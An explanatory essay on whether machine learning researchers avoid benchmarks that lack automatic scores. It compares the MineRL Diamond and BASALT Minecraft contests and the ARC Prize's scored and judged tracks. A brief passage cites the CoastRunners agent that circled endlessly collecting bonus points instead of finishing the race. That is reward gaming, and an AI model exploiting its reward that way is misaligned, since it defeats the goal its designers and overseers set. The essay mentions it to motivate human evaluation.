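# Whether machine learning researchers avoid benchmarks that have no automatic score

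## What an automatic score is and how the field came to rely on it

In machine learning, programs improve at a task by learning from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks that each have their own data or environment and a way of scoring. A program computes the score on some benchmarks, and people judge the system's output on others. If researchers favour benchmarks scored by a program, then the field chooses problems partly by whether they have an automatic score, and not only by their importance.

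The difference shows in two tasks from Minecraft, an open-world video game where players dig up, combine and stack blocks. An agent (a program that acts in the game) must obtain a diamond in one task and build a house in the style of the village in the other.

The diamond is easy to score because the game software records everything the player carries, and a few lines of code can check that inventory at any moment. Code can also give credit for progress, since a player needs a series of tools and materials before getting the diamond. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset and benchmark for Minecraft agents, includes a similar task, in which the agent must make a diamond shovel and earns a reward each time it obtains the next resource it needs. A program that gives a learning agent this kind of feedback is called a reward function.

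The house is harder to score automatically. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed a contest around such tasks, including building a new house in the same style as its neighbours without damaging the village. The official task description also requires "an appropriate location" (reproduced in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, 2021). The game has a variable for how many planks the player carries, but none for style or appropriateness. A programmer could write a rule requiring four walls, a roof, a door, and that four in five blocks be of a kind used in nearby houses. But that rule would accept a windowless box and might reject a handsome house with an unusual porch.

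Such a rule is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that researchers use in place of the one that matters. Shah and colleagues expected any hard-coded reward for a realistic task to be a rough proxy at best. They cited the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent that learned from the game's points circled forever to collect bonus items and never finished the race. For the village house they therefore planned to use human evaluation, in which people rate or compare the outputs of systems and their judgements decide the result. People would watch videos of two agents and say which had done better. The organisers called human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" because they could see no other measure that would work without the formal specification they lacked. They conceded that a second round of judging would not reproduce the same scores exactly.

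### Benchmarks, leaderboards and the labels behind them

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task or ability and that researchers have adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four components: a problem, data, a metric and a leaderboard, which is a public ranking of systems by their scores.

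The usual score is an average. Suppose the test set holds n examples, each a pair of an input xᵢ and a recorded right answer yᵢ. A model f receives the input and returns f(xᵢ), and a function ℓ measures how far that is from yᵢ; in the simplest case ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The error of the model on the benchmark is then

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, has a standard test set of 10,000 images. A computer can calculate a model's score on them in moments, without anyone having to look at the model's answers.

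But people had to supply the yᵢ. ImageNet is the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision after 2012. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reports that about 49,000 online workers from 167 countries spent several years deciding whether each of its pictures showed what it was supposed to show. ImageNet's automatic score reuses those judgements for every later system, without further human labelling.

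Reusing a fixed answer key makes scores less accurate. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a picture of a head in a green baseball cap, which could defensibly be labelled "cap", "hat", "green hat", "baseball cap" or "head". The answer key contains only one of these labels, so the scoring program marks the other four wrong. One remedy is to run the systems first and then have people judge the systems' answers. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running American series of contests for search systems, does this. Its stored judgements can also be used to score later systems, but nobody has judged the documents that only a new system finds.

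An automatic score, also called a programmatic success metric, is a success measure that a program computes without a person looking at the result. Whether a benchmark has one is a matter of degree, which depends on how much human judging each new system requires. The diamond task never requires any, and ImageNet requires no more because people labeled its images years ago. The search contests need some fresh judging, and the village house task needs people to watch every new agent.

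### How the common task method arose

Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs made what Hardt and Recht count as the first machine learning benchmark. In 1959, Highleyman and a colleague, Louis Kamentsky, built a scanner and collected 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers, storing the 1,800 characters on punch cards. They used the data to test a recognition method devised by Woody Bledsoe and reported that they could not reproduce its results. Bledsoe was surprised by the low numbers and asked for the data, so Highleyman mailed him the cards. Bledsoe tuned the method on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other ten, and got an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used the same division and reached 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, and found informally that human readers misread 15.7% of the characters. Because everyone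 used the same data, a dispute over one method had become a ranking of several. The dataset was not widely adopted, however. Fewer than twenty copies may ever have existed, and Highleyman had left the research by 1963.

Shared scoring became general because funders lost trust in speech and language research. John Pierce, a research manager at Bell Labs, co-wrote the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation and later attacked speech recognition in a letter entitled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He accused researchers of "glamour and deceit", saying they had fallen for attractive theories and neglected what their systems could do. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to the official who later revived the field, Church (2017) blames these attacks for a long period of scarce funding.

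The distrust had some basis. Kenneth Church, a graduate student during the artificial intelligence boom of the late 1970s, remembers a kind of pyramid scheme. According to Church and Hestness, each grant proposal promised more than the last, and when the money ran out, researchers declared the old problems solved and moved on to grander ones. Before Church published a 1988 paper on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, others in the field told him that this problem, and all the rest of syntax, was already solved.

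In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, got round the distrust by having a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, prepare shared speech data, and by grading the programme on how well systems recognised the speech. One early dataset was TIMIT, which contains recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. A prototype was released on CD-ROM in December 1988. The arrangement became known as the common task framework, or common task method. Raji and colleagues, following the statistician David Donoho, list its ingredients: public training data, enrolled competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores their submissions.

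Accounts of why funders wanted this differ in emphasis. According to Church, they wanted protection against being fooled. A sponsor could plot the scores over time and show the plot to other sponsors, and Church judges that no other kind of programme could have won American money at the time. The linguist Mark Liberman puts more weight on small gains, because a fixed task with a numerical score lets a sponsor see steady improvement even when breakthroughs are rare. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* reports that Liberman also thinks a metric for decades-long research can be crude as long as it is efficient and roughly aligned with the distant goal. One example is word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition. It adds up the words that a system substitutes, drops and inserts, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript, so an error in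 "the" counts as much as an error in "not". Donoho's account, as Raji and colleagues use it, stresses Pierce's contrast between would-be theory and actual performance.

These are largely the recollections of the side that won, and later historians of benchmarking rely on them, so the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, one detail bears directly on whether researchers avoid benchmarks that have no automatic score. Church recalls, in a passage that Hardt and Recht quote, that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour. Wayne had set up the scores for sponsors, but researchers found that a score they could compute themselves was useful in their daily work.

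According to Church and Hestness, evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" to describe machine learning today, where researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score. The common task method allows human judges, and the search contests used them from the start. But the method requires a referee everyone trusts and a score that can be produced repeatedly, and human judges can meet the first requirement much more easily than the second.

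### What "avoid" could mean

To say that researchers avoid a benchmark is to say something about motives, which leave little trace. Four kinds of behaviour can be counted.

Avoidance can take four forms. The plainest is that fewer teams enter a contest with human judges than a comparable one with an automatic score. Teams that do enter can submit once or twice instead of fifty times. Researchers can also publish fewer papers, which shows up over years rather than in a single contest season. Finally, they can keep working on a problem that needs human judgement but report a proxy that a program can compute. Counts of entrants and papers will miss this last form, because the topic looks as busy as ever.

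All four need a comparison, and good ones are scarce because benchmarks differ in many ways at once. Some benchmarks may also never be built because would-be organisers expect human evaluation to be too much trouble, and no count can show whether researchers would have avoided them.

### Six rival explanations

Suppose that one of these patterns does turn up. At least six different causes could produce it, and they predict different things.

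1. Researchers may have a taste for numbers as such. They like the look of an objective figure, and would choose the automatic score even if human judgements arrived as quickly and cost as little.

2. Feedback from people may be too slow or too noisy for iteration, the cycle of changing a method and finding out whether the change helped. The noise is easy to underestimate. If judges choose between two nearly equal systems, the share of votes that one of them wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n after n independent votes. A hundred votes leave a margin of some ten percentage points either way, and it takes ten thousand to bring that down to one. On this explanation the avoidance should shrink wherever feedback becomes fast and plentiful, even if people still provide it. The makers of *BEDD* evidently felt the problem: they added the diamond shovel to a set of tasks without reward functions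 in order to allow quick iteration.

3. Judges cost money. If that is the whole trouble, a sponsor who pays for the judging should make it disappear.

4. Tasks without an automatic score may simply be harder, and researchers may be avoiding the difficulty. History gives this some support. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that the turn to data and evaluation in the 1990s was also a deliberate retreat from grand problems to simple, solvable ones, so in that field scored tasks and easier tasks came in together. The explanation predicts that researchers will also shun scored tasks of equal difficulty.

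5. The contests may differ in prizes, publicity or ease of entry. A famous competition with working starter code will outdraw an obscure one whatever the scoring.

6. Researchers may be responding to what reviewers and funders reward. Reviewers in computational linguistics once favoured papers from their own school of thought, and Church and Hestness find that they now grade more on numbers than on insight. A young researcher who needs publications would then pick scored tasks without any personal liking for them, and would switch if reviewers began to insist on human evaluation.

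Several of these six explanations can be true together, and some are hard to separate. If a subsidy revives a human-judged benchmark, it remains unclear whether price or delay had kept people away, because the money also buys more judges, and more judges give faster and steadier feedback. Reviewers may reward scores partly because sponsors once relied on them to guard against exaggeration. A taste for numbers for their own sake is the hardest explanation to establish, because the preference would have to remain when speed, cost, difficulty, publicity and professional reward were all equal, and benchmarks almost never differ only in scoring.

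## Two Minecraft contests, one scored by a program and one by people

The diamond and village house tasks resemble those in two contests built on MineRL, a software library that lets programs play Minecraft. In MineRL Diamond, which ran in 2019, 2020 and 2021, entrants had to make an agent that could obtain a diamond. In MineRL BASALT, which ran in 2021 and 2022, they had to make agents that could do four jobs, including building the house. Both contests took place in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They shared several organisers, a chat server and a hosting company, AIcrowd, but a program ranked the entries in Diamond and people ranked them in BASALT. Few pairs of benchmarks are this similar, although the scoring was not the only difference.

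### How Diamond computed a score

An agent in MineRL Diamond started at a random spot in a newly generated world. It received a small picture of the view ahead and a list of what it carried, and it chose an action 20 times a second. An attempt, or episode, ended when the agent obtained a diamond or died, or after 15 minutes of game time.

In *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022), the program rewarded the agent the first time it obtained each item in an episode: 1 for a log, 2 for planks, 4 each for a stick and a crafting table, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 16 for stone, 32 each for a furnace and a stone pickaxe, 64 for iron ore, 128 for an iron ingot, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. The agent's score was its average total over 100 episodes.

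The rewards climb steeply because the organisers wanted to favour agents that got further over agents that did the early steps reliably. An agent that reached the diamond in one episode out of ten and got nothing in the other nine would score 157, while one that collected everything up to the stone pickaxe in every episode would score 99.

However, an automatic score needs extra rules and checks. The organisers wanted general learning methods, but the program could not detect whether a skill was learned or scripted by hand. In the main "research" track, they scrambled the agent's inputs and actions so that no person could read them, capped training at eight million game steps, inspected the code and retrained the finalists' agents themselves. They also took first place away from the original 2020 winner for breaking the rules. BASALT needed far fewer rules and checks. Its judges looked only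 at how well the agent had done the job, so the organisers could allow almost any method, and contestants asked hardly any questions about the rules.

Diamond was also very hard. In three years, no agent obtained a diamond under the research rules. The winning research entry of 2021 scored 76.97, compared with 39.55 for the best valid entry of 2020. Agents found diamonds only in a new beginners' track, which allowed scripts and unlimited training. The best of these agents found diamonds in 21 of 100 episodes and scored 645.55.

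### How BASALT turned votes into scores

BASALT described its four tasks in English and supplied no reward function. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the wording that contestants saw in 2022. In FindCave, the agent had three minutes to find a cave without digging down from the surface. In MakeWaterfall, it had to build "a beautiful waterfall" and then take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ended the episode counted as the picture. The third task was to build a pen beside a village house and enclose at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village. The fourth was to build a house. Contestants also received recordings of people doing each task and a baseline agent the organisers had trained to imitate those recordings.

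To rank the entries, the organisers recorded videos of every agent in the same test worlds. Judges who had read the task description then made pairwise comparisons, each between two videos of the same task in the same world, and could call a draw.

The organisers fed these votes into TrueSkill, a rating system that Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006. TrueSkill treats each agent's skill as an unknown number and stores a best guess μ and an uncertainty σ. Leaving draws aside, the predicted chance that agent A beats agent B is

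P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β measures how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. After each vote the winner's μ rises and the loser's falls. The change is larger if the result was a surprise, and larger for an agent whose σ is still high. A draw pulls the two ratings together. The organisers chose each new pair to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible, and they collected votes until the order settled. In 2021 that took thousands of votes.

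Each agent now had a separate rating for each task. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in their *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, had planned to standardise these ratings, which means subtracting the average m of all entries on the task and dividing by their standard deviation s. But if every agent fails a task in the same way, s is tiny and the division inflates trivial differences. Suppose three agents have ratings of 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1. Then s is about 0.08, and a lead of a tenth of a point over the average becomes a lead of 1.2. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1:

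normalised score = (x − m) / max(s, 1).

With that floor the lead stays at 0.1. An entry's final score was the average of its four normalised scores.

The *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The team KAIROS won with an average score of 0.67 because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task; it was slightly below average on both the cave and the house. The next two teams, obsidian and NotYourRL, averaged 0.61 and 0.55. The uncertainty in a typical agent's TrueSkill score was 0.7 on each task. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the average has an uncertainty of up to 0.35, about three times the gap between first and third place. The organisers accepted that a second round of judging could have reordered the top three.

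BASALT's scores are also meaningful only within the group of agents that produced them. Diamond's organisers could show that the best research score had nearly doubled in a year, but BASALT's 2021 and 2022 scores can't be compared this way because they are on different scales.

Judging was expensive too. In 2022 the organisers recruited 65 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept 3,049 comparisons after discarding 417 of poor quality. *BEDD*, the paper that later published these votes, reports 273 hours of labour and a cost of $14,849, slightly more than the $14,000 in prizes that the top three teams received. The cost comes to about $4.90 per comparison, or $870 for each of the 17 players that the judges compared.

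### Who entered and how often

Kanervisto and colleagues published the participation figures for Diamond, and Milani and colleagues those for BASALT. The last column divides submissions by teams.

| Contest | Teams | Individuals | Submissions | Submissions per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond 2019 | 47 | 1,115 | 662 | 14.1 |
| Diamond 2020 | 95 | 707 | 490 | 5.2 |
| Diamond 2021 | 59 | 468 | 1,190 | 20.2 |
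| BASALT 2021 | 37 | 358 | 271 | 7.3 |
| BASALT 2022 | 63 | 446 | 504 | 8.0 |

The 2021 retrospective gives rounder figures for registrations, about 450 for Diamond and 300 for BASALT, with the same numbers of submissions.

In 2021 Diamond received 4.4 times as many submissions as BASALT. Most of the gap came from repeated attempts. Diamond had only 1.6 times as many teams and 1.3 times as many people, but each team submitted about 2.8 times as often. If BASALT had attracted 59 teams, as Diamond did, and kept its own submission rate, it would have received about 430 submissions, still far short of Diamond's 1,190. Researchers did sign up for the contest with human judges, but they submitted to it far less often.

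The difference may be larger than these averages suggest. A BASALT team had to supply a separate agent for each of four tasks, and under the contest's starter instructions, each submission named one task. If each of the 271 submissions counted as an attempt at one task, the average team made fewer than two attempts at each. Only ten teams submitted agents for all four.

### What the organisers blamed

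Obscurity is an unlikely reason for the low numbers. The organisers had advertised BASALT on a Berkeley research blog, Twitter and Hacker News, and the technology site VentureBeat and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had covered it. Shah and colleagues suspected four other causes, while granting that the exact ones were hard to know:

- The submission system was awkward, particularly with four tasks, and some people found the contest's web page confusing.
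- Learning from human feedback is hard to get started on, and without a reward function contestants could not easily tell whether a change had helped.
- The public leaderboard collected too few votes during the contest to rank anyone reliably.
- Even finding a cave, which the organisers had meant to be easy, was difficult enough to slow iteration.

This list of causes is the organisers' guess, and they report no survey of contestants or of people who stayed away. But it fits the figures, because two of the causes concern feedback, and poor feedback would reduce repeated attempts more than sign-ups.

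Before the contest, Shah and colleagues estimated that judging one submission would cost about $100, so they decided to pay for judges only at the end. (At that price, judging as many submissions as Diamond received would have cost $119,000.) Until then, the leaderboard rankings depended on volunteers. Under the plan, contestants would have to judge their rivals' agents after making their own first submission, and judging each new set of four agents would take an hour or two. AIcrowd's contest page also invited visitors to vote and offered them a lottery with five $100 prizes. The page warned that working without reward functions might mean "a slower and more complicated workflow".

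Too few people voted, and the order of the public leaderboard was completely different from the final ranking by paid judges. A team that revised its agent in August and checked whether its rank improved therefore learned almost nothing. Diamond's contestants also had to wait, because MineRL runs at no more than about 300 steps a second, so 100 full-length episodes take at least an hour and forty minutes on one copy of the game. But their score was based on 100 attempts, and they could run the same test on their own machines.

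The organisers also found that the two weeks they had set aside for the final judging were too short. They finished only about a week before the conference workshop and advised future organisers to allow three months.

### How the teams trained their agents

Diamond's rewards ranked the finished agents and also gave each agent something to learn from during training. BASALT had neither a ranking program nor a training signal, so the contest cannot show which absence mattered more to researchers. Someone who works on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, might have been happy with human judges but not known how to begin training an agent without rewards.

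The organisers hoped human feedback would fill the gap, so they allowed each team up to ten hours of live feedback during training. People could, for example, compare two clips of the agent's behaviour. None of the top teams in 2021 used it. Only about five teams in the contest developed their own method; the others modified or extended the imitation baseline.

KAIROS combined learned navigation with hand-written routines and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The runner-up, obsidian, relied entirely on imitating the recorded demonstrations. NotYourRL set out to learn from human preferences but said it ran short of time, so it had a program generate the preferences instead. The program always ranked a clip of a human player above a clip of the agent, a clip of the agent above one of random behaviour, and a late clip above an early one. The team used these labels to train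 a reward model, a network that predicts which clip a judge would prefer. The model's predictions were correct more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of its final entry.

The organisers had themselves suggested something similar for the development stage. Their proposal recommended testing feedback methods first on MineRL tasks that did have rewards, such as chopping trees, with a program standing in for the judge. If R(τ) is the total reward in a clip τ, the program prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

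P(τ₁ > τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))].

β sets how consistent the simulated judge is. When β is zero, the judge picks at random, and when β is high, it nearly always picks the clip with more reward. The method gives instant, free comparisons, but only on tasks that already have an automatic score.

In 2022 the winning team, GoUp, trained image detectors to find caves, animals and flat ground, and used hand-written scripts to build. In the comments under *BASALT*, the contest's launch announcement on the forum LessWrong, an organiser had predicted that hand-written rules would not suffice without a great deal of effort, and added that a paper about solving the tasks that way would be "embarrassing". Two other teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, built systems that learned from people's preferences between clips. Both finished slightly below the imitation baseline but received research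 prizes. The human judges therefore favoured methods that the organisers did not want to encourage, and contestants had to choose between a better rank and a more publishable idea.

### How far the comparison holds

The 2021 figures overstate Diamond's appeal. That year the contest added a beginners' track with scripted starter agents, notebooks that ran in a web browser and a video guide to submitting. Kanervisto and colleagues believe that this track explains the rise in activity, and their figures support this explanation. The number of submissions that scored above zero before the final round rose from 36 in 2020 to 55 in 2021, but in the research track it stayed at 36.

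In 2020, Diamond had no beginners' track, and its organisers scrambled the agents' inputs and actions for the first time. It received 490 submissions that year, slightly fewer than BASALT's 504 in 2022, and fewer per team. A program scored Diamond in all three of its years, yet its rate ranged from 5 to 20 submissions per team. Changes in the rules and in ease of entry can therefore shift that rate by more than the difference between the two contests in 2021.

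Comparing the contests' first editions avoids some of these problems, since neither had a beginners' track. Diamond drew 14 submissions per team in 2019, and BASALT drew 7 in 2021. The gap is smaller than in the 2021 comparison but still in Diamond's favour. However, the first editions ran two years apart, and Diamond had the advantage of novelty.

BASALT's growth in 2022 is also hard to attribute to a greater tolerance for human judges. The organisers added an introductory track in which agents had to make a diamond shovel and a program computed the score. Milani and colleagues think this track accounts for part of the increase, but they do not report how many of the 504 submissions went to it. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, the regular prizes rose from $11,000 to $20,000, with another $100,000 on offer for agents that judges preferred to human players at least half the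 time on three of the four tasks. Contestants could also start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had already learned to play Minecraft from recorded games. The number of teams that Milani and colleagues count as beating the baseline barely changed, from 10 to 11, and they infer that most of the newcomers were inexperienced. However, the final rankings place three of the teams they counted below the baseline in each year.

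The difficulty of the BASALT tasks made the votes less informative. In 2021 judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw. When two agents both wander about and build nothing, even a careful judge has little basis for preferring one. In 2022, when agents that started from VPT could at least find their way around, draws fell to 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for pens and houses. Milani and colleagues caution that the switch from a few hired contractors to Mechanical Turk workers may explain some of the change. The draws raised the number of votes needed for a reliable comparison well above what near-equal skill alone would require.

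The agents also remained far below human level. In 2022, two of the organisers, both expert players, recorded their own attempts, and judges compared these with the agents' attempts. The two players' average scores were 2.43 and 2.17. GoUp scored 0.73, the runner-up 0.13, the imitation baseline −0.32 and an agent that acted at random −1.35.

Difficulty alone cannot explain why BASALT's teams made so few attempts, because Diamond's main goal was also out of reach. An agent in Diamond that had learned to make a wooden pickaxe scored higher than one that could only chop wood, and its makers could see this the same day. An agent in BASALT that had learned to walk to a good building site, but did nothing there, might still get a draw. With many more judges, or judges who marked partial progress, BASALT might also have visibly rewarded small improvements.

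Slow and noisy feedback is therefore the best-supported explanation for avoidance here, followed closely by ease of entry. The cost of judging also contributed, because it left the public leaderboard to volunteers. Sponsors paid for the final judging, but too late to help anyone improve an agent, so the contest does not fairly test whether a subsidy would have solved the problem. A preference for numbers in themselves is not needed to explain either contest, and some teams entered both. One of them, PA-P, came second in the first round of Diamond's research track in 2021 and last in BASALT.

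### What became of the two tasks

After two years of BASALT, the organisers turned it into a standing benchmark, which they published in 2023 as *BEDD*. It includes 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks and all 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 contest, along with the judges' written reasons and their answers to more specific questions, such as which player had chosen the better spot for a waterfall. NeurIPS selected the paper for an oral presentation, which few papers receive. The stored votes were meant to save later researchers money. People still have to judge a new agent, but it can join a ranking whose other members already have ratings. The organisers also proposed automated judging for quick checks during development, but insisted that people do the final evaluation.

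Researchers also still use the diamond task, but its automatic score has not made every result comparable. *BEDD* complained that many claims to have solved it involved simplified game rules or information that a human player would not see. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reported an agent called Mirror, which generates a video of what should happen next and then works out the actions that would produce it. After learning from recordings of human play, Mirror obtained a diamond in 5.5% of hour-long episodes, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4, the previous best of its kind.

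Newer Minecraft benchmarks mostly don't use people to score agents. *MineEvolve* (2026) measures how often agents succeed at 70 tasks that range from wooden tools to diamonds and armour. *MineExplorer* (2026) scores agents by rules and uses human annotators to check those rules. The annotators watch videos of an agent, mark which steps it completed, and rate whether the scene was a fair test.

Ryu and colleagues also tested Mirror on the four BASALT tasks, but for fairness they replaced the human judges' votes with yes-or-no criteria. An agent passes FindCave if it enters a cave or ravine. It passes MakeWaterfall if it pours out the water and is facing the waterfall at the end, whether or not the waterfall is beautiful. By these criteria, Mirror found a cave in 82% of the test worlds and made a waterfall in 36%, without any recordings of which keys human players pressed. It never completed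 a pen or a house, and neither did any other agent that relied on learning.

Fairness is a different reason from cost or delay, and in this case it comes closest to a preference for objective figures for their own sake. Cost may also have mattered. Ryu and colleagues compared eleven methods, and at the 2022 rate of $870 per method, human judging would have cost more than $9,000.

GoUp came closer to human players on the yes-or-no criteria than in the scores from the 2022 judges. Its scripts built a house that met the criteria in 91% of the worlds, against 100% for human players. The judges gave GoUp's houses 1.11, the two human players' houses 2.28 and 2.34, and the imitation baseline's −0.42, which put GoUp a little more than halfway from the baseline to the human players.

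## Prize contests with a scored track and a judged track

The two Minecraft contests differed in their tasks as well as their scoring. Some prize contests offer a closer comparison because they have one track scored by a program and another judged by people, with the same organisers, topic and publicity. The ARC Prize, an annual contest in abstract reasoning, has had both kinds of track since 2024.

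### Puzzles for a program and papers for judges

The contest uses a kind of visual puzzle that the AI researcher François Chollet first published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system may make two predictions for each new grid. It gets 1 if either matches the right answer exactly and 0 otherwise, and its final score is the average of these results.

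Teams upload their code to Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts machine learning contests, and Kaggle runs it without internet access. In 2025, leaderboard scores during the contest came from one set of 120 puzzles, and the final ranking came from another 120.

ARC Prize also has a track for papers, which people judge. The 2025 rules required each paper to explain the approach behind an eligible Kaggle entry, so nobody could enter the judged track without also entering the scored one.

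ARC Prize (2024), which runs the contest, published the first year's counts of teams and entries. Chollet and colleagues give the 2025 counts and the number of papers in both years. The 2026 figures come from a news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and deserve some caution because Faisal dates the 2025 contest's 90 papers to 2024.

| Edition | Teams | Scored entries | Entries per team | Papers | Papers per 100 teams |
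|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 12.4 | 47 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 10.4 | 90 | 6.2 |
| 2026 | 8,466 | 98,208 | 11.6 | 708 | 8.4 |

### Why uploads outnumber papers

In 2025 the program scored 168 entries for every paper that went to the judges. That ratio greatly overstates any avoidance, because a paper takes more work than an upload. A team may change one setting and upload its code again the same afternoon, but a paper has to explain a whole method. If each upload took an hour and the average paper took 168 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, which is plausible for a research paper, teams would have put equal effort into the two tracks.

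Counting teams is fairer, but it still exaggerates the gap, because many teams in a Kaggle contest have no new method to write about. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) says that Kaggle contests encourage or even require people to share their code. A newcomer can therefore start from somebody else's program. The number of teams that had something original to report is unknown, but it must be well below 1,455.

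All five teams that won money for their scores in 2025 wrote papers, which ARC Prize (2025) links to, as did three of the five winners in 2024. The teams in first, third and fifth place in 2025 also received honourable mentions in the judged track. These teams had already done well under automatic scoring, so they would have had the least reason to enter the judged track if researchers disliked human judges as such.

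The number of papers nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while scored entries fell by 15%. The prizes are unlikely to explain this, because ARC Prize paid the same amounts in both years. A fixed aversion to judges cannot explain it either. One possible cause is that people who entered in 2024 needed a second year to develop an idea worth publishing.

### Which track paid better

ARC Prize paid more for papers than for high scores in both 2024 and 2025. Each year, the five top-scoring teams shared $50,000, while eight papers shared $87,500. The best paper won $50,000, twice as much as the top-scoring team.

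The judged track also had far fewer competitors. In 2025, about one in 11 papers on that track won money, compared with one in 291 teams on the scored track. Prize money averaged $972 per paper entered and $34 per team entered.

These sums leave out the Grand Prize, which nobody won in either year. For 2025 it was $700,000, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. A team had to solve 85% of the final puzzles to get a share, and the best team solved 24%. Even if someone had been certain to win it, the scored track would have offered only $515 per team, little more than half the figure for papers.

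Most teams passed up the track with the better average payout, so higher average winnings cannot explain why the scored track drew more people. Their choice does not show that they preferred automatic scoring to human judging. A team could not know in advance how few papers would arrive, and a weak paper has a much smaller chance of winning than the average suggests. The extra money also had to compensate for weeks of writing.

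The judges chose different work from the entries that scored highest. The best paper of 2025, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, described a tiny network that solved 8% of the harder puzzles introduced that year. The third-placed paper described a system that learned each puzzle without any earlier training and solved 4%. The winning score on the scored track was 24%. Unlike BASALT's judges, who saw only what the agents did, the ARC judges read about the method, so they could reward an idea that did not yet work well.

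### The larger contest of 2026

ARC Prize expanded the contest in 2026. The ARC Prize overview lists three tracks and $2 million in prizes. One of the two scored tracks kept the grid puzzles. The other used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments where an agent receives no instructions and has to discover the goal. ARC Prize reserved $700,000 of the $850,000 in its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* for an agent with a perfect score.

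The judged track was to have $450,000 in prizes, about five times what papers had won the year before. Only $75,000 was guaranteed. The organisers could award the rest to papers that scored above 4.5 out of 5.

ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* sets out how judges were to mark. They gave each paper from 0 to 5 in six categories:

- accuracy, which depended on the entry's score on the leaderboard
- universality, or how well the approach would work on other problems
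- progress, or how much the paper raised the chance of anyone reaching 85%
- theory, or how well it explained why the approach worked
- completeness
- novelty

All six categories counted equally, so the judged track was itself partly scored by a program. Suppose a paper received full marks in the five other categories and a mark of *a* for accuracy. If the overall mark was the average, the paper passed 4.5 only if

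(25 + *a*) / 6 > 4.5, that is, *a* > 2.

Contestants could therefore submit a brilliant paper about an entry that solved almost nothing, but that paper could not win a share of the larger pool.

Papers increased almost eightfold from 2025 to 2026, while scored entries increased 6.5-fold and teams 5.8-fold. The share of teams that wrote a paper may have grown more than the table shows, because Faisal's total of 8,466 teams combines two Kaggle contests and may count teams that entered both twice. If every team entered both, there were only 4,233 teams and nearly 17 papers per 100 teams.

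It's hard to say what caused the growth. Prize money rose in both kinds of track, the interactive environments were new, and language models may have made code and papers quicker to produce. But the judged track has grown faster than the scored one for two years in a row. Human judging evidently didn't deter teams when the prizes were large and the contest was well known.

The ARC Prize is also only a partial test of whether researchers avoid human evaluation. BASALT's ranking depended entirely on its judges, but ARC's judges grade an explanation of a system that a program has already scored. An author can improve the system against the automatic score for months and turn to the judges only at the end, which is much easier than working on a task where a person has to confirm every improvement.

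### What the automatic score offers besides prizes

A Kaggle team sees its score on the leaderboard puzzles while it can still change its program. Entrants who submit a paper get a single decision after the deadline, and under the 2026 rules they don't see their marks. If they lose, they can't tell whether the judges found the theory weak or the idea unoriginal.

A system can also check its own work on these puzzles. Jeremy Berman's 2025 entry had a language model propose many possible rules in plain English, test them on the example pairs and revise the promising ones. Chollet and colleagues call this a refinement loop and consider it the main theme of that year's progress. The company Poetiq built one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's accuracy from 31% to 54%, although the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

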